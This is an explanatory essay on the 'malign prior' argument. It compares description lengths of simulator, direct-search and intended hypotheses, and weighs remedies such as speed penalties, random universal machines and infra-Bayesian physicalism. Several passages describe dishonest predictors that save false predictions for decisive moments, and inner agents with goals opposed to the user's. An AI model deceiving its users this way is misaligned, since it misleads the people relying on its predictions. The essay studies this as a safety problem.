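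The saving on unsuitable universes nearly disappears as well. If a program draws universes one after another and each takes about equally long to run, a result that comes after k failures has taken k + 1 times as long as one that comes at once. The factor gained by skipping failures falls from 1/a to

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{(1-a)^k}{k+1}=\frac{\ln(1/a)}{1-a}$$

For a saving of 96 bits, this factor is about 67, or only 6 bits. It applies equally to direct search and to the simulators, unless the simulators can identify promising universes without running them.

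A speed penalty also makes programs that simulate no universe competitive. A program that predicts the footage in $10^{20}$ steps incurs a 66-bit time penalty, so it can be 332 bits longer than one that runs our universe for $10^{120}$ steps and still have the same weight. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* warns that limits on running time will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because it is a very inefficient way to compute anything. The best remaining program might then be an efficient predictor that doesn't correspond to a scientific theory.

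Such a predictor may not be honest. Dai raised this problem when discussing a predictor Cohen had designed. An exact simulation of quantum physics may be extremely slow on an ordinary computer. An intelligent being with a reason to predict us could look for fast approximations, and a program that contains such a being may be shorter than one that lists the approximations directly. Xu cites a similar argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can search for and run other programs, which may be neither fast nor honest.

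Cohen's predictor used a much harsher penalty, multiplying a model's weight by a constant β for each step of computation. Christiano calculated that with β = 0.999, the weight of a physical model that ran for $10^{15}$ steps would fall by a factor of $e^{10^{12}}$, a penalty of about 1.4 trillion bits. But the penalty applied only to running the model, not to the computation used to write it. A short program could therefore compute the predictions in advance and store them in a table, adding only a few bits to its length. Cohen accepted the criticism and put the chance that simulators would dominate his original version at about one in five.

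The best-supported claim about limiting running time is a bound on total error. Another commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient program in that class by at most about that program's length in bits. The full prior has the same kind of guarantee, but neither guarantee stops a dishonest program from saving its few false predictions for the moments that matter. The commenter who had warned about excluding our own universe replied that he might pay $400 for a post explaining how such error bounds could rule this out. It is still only a hope that honest predictors will usually be faster than dishonest ones.

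### A machine chosen at random

Simulators do best against predictors whose machines suit their universe, so a predictor could try choosing its universal machine at random.

Suppose that the Game of Life takes 32 bits on one machine in a billion and 256 bits on all the others. If the predictor draws one machine and uses it, the simulators' laws have only a one-in-a-billion chance of taking 32 bits. Otherwise they take 256 bits, and the 224-bit gain is lost.

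Averaging the priors of all the machines works much less well. The favourable machine contributes a weight of $10^{-9}\times2^{-32}$, or about $2^{-62}$, so the simulators' laws effectively take 62 bits. Averaging adds only 30 bits, because a mixture gives any hypothesis at least the weight that its most favourable member gives it, multiplied by that member's share of the mixture.

Even a single draw may not remove the simulators' lead. With laws of 256 bits, the simulators in the first total still lead direct search by 407 bits and the intended hypothesis by 715, mainly because the rival programs have long definitions and decoders.

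Xu proposes letting the machine depend on very precise historical data, so that simulators would need to run a simulation that takes a lot of computation to predict which one we use. He hopes that no civilisation would then have a special reason to care about our decision. He says this requires that precise histories are hard to simulate, even for universes with enormous computing power, and that civilisations in different universes can't coordinate to share the work of covering many machines.

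The first assumption conflicts with the rest of the simulators' task, because they already need a nearly exact model of our world to reproduce the camera's footage. If the historical data affect the footage, the simulators have to get them right anyway. The data would therefore have to be hard to reconstruct and leave little trace in anything the camera sees.

No theorem shows that choosing a machine at random makes the prior safe. The proven limit on how much switching machines can change description lengths applies to the simulators' program as well as to the intended one.

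### Hypotheses that must contain the predictor

Kosoy traced the simulators' advantage to the bridge rule, which connects the physical world a hypothesis describes to the predictor's observations. In her proposed framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes a world in which the predictor itself is running, so it doesn't need a separate bridge rule that would add to its length.

A rough calculation shows how much might change. Remove the bridge rule from the intended hypothesis, and remove the reading rule and the choice of a stream from the simulators' program. The simulators' lead becomes

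$$\log_2(1/a)-K(P')-K(I'\mid P')-\log_2(1/p)$$

The intended hypothesis now leads by 7 bits in the first total (96 − 96 − 7 = −7), by 298 in the second and by 98 in the third. A lead of 7 bits leaves the simulators with about 1% of the probability, down from practically all of it. Safeguards that make an AI stop when its plausible hypotheses disagree could then work, because the intended hypothesis would easily be within the 30 bits that Christiano thinks they require.

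This arithmetic assumes that the framework removes those entries and leaves the others unchanged, which nobody has shown. Kosoy claims that it would remove the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage in length, not that it would eliminate them. She also suspects that two agents in the same universe who both use the framework would come to share beliefs, so a predictor couldn't be deceived about its situation unless its user was too. But she says she doesn't "have a proof or even a theorem statement".

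Some evidence for simulators could still count after the change. Kosoy imagines a case where the only explanation for a physical constant's value is that simulators like to simulate universes with that value. She thinks a predictor would then be right to take the simulators seriously. The simulator hypothesis would get its weight from explaining the laws of physics, not just the predictor's point of view.

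The change may also fail if the predictor learns to reason this way without being designed to. Kosoy suggests that an agent whose hypotheses need bridge rules might find a hypothesis that is itself an agent without bridge rules and aims to be a successful hypothesis. That inner agent might resist the simulators but still have goals that conflict with the user's.

Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, but he doubts that this is enough, because simulators also gain by concentrating on decisions that matter. He thinks a complete remedy has to judge actions by their consequences for what the user values, and treat prediction only as a means to that end. Hypotheses about simulators could then dominate predictions of what one camera will record and still have little influence on the choice of action.

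On the same issue, the reviewer John Wentworth noted that the prior's error guarantees cover only worlds that some program can compute, which excludes a world whose future depends on the output of an uncomputable predictor. He therefore expects the problem to go away once there are good methods for reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner. Christiano replied that simulators need only recognise important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback, and he didn't see how a better treatment of self-reference would prevent that.

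### Checking a total

The first thing to check in any total is whether every entry uses the same machine. The first total above measures the simulator hypothesis in a language where the Game of Life takes almost no bits, and the second measures the intended hypothesis in a language suited to describing cameras. A quick test is to divide each length by the number of bits an operation takes in that language and ask whether anyone could write the program with so few operations.

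Some entries have to change together. If intelligent life is rare among simple universes, the simulators' universe takes more bits to specify, but skipping uninhabited universes also saves more bits. If a sensor is hard to define, the bridge rule and the search instructions both become longer. Raising only one number in either pair changes the result without any new evidence.

A total also needs a column for direct search. Xu and Wyeth compare simulators with more ordinary explanations, so a large lead there doesn't show that simulators would control the prediction. At Cohen's 30 bits, direct search beats simulators even in the total designed to favour them. Any change to the predictor has to apply to every column, because a speed penalty or a new machine also alters the length of the honest programs.

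A winner's lead is less secure if changing the assumed bits could erase it. In the first total, the simulators lead direct search by 631 bits, but the search instructions contain 750 assumed bits. In the second, the intended hypothesis leads by 12 bits, and nearly half of its bridge rule is 70 assumed bits. The 46-bit lead in the third depends on search instructions whose only published estimate runs from 18 to 100 bits and may still be too low. The simulators' lead over the intended hypothesis in the first total is more secure, because it only falls from 939 bits to 189 if the definitions and decoder take no bits, but it still depends on Xu's guess that 64 cells are enough to start intelligent life.
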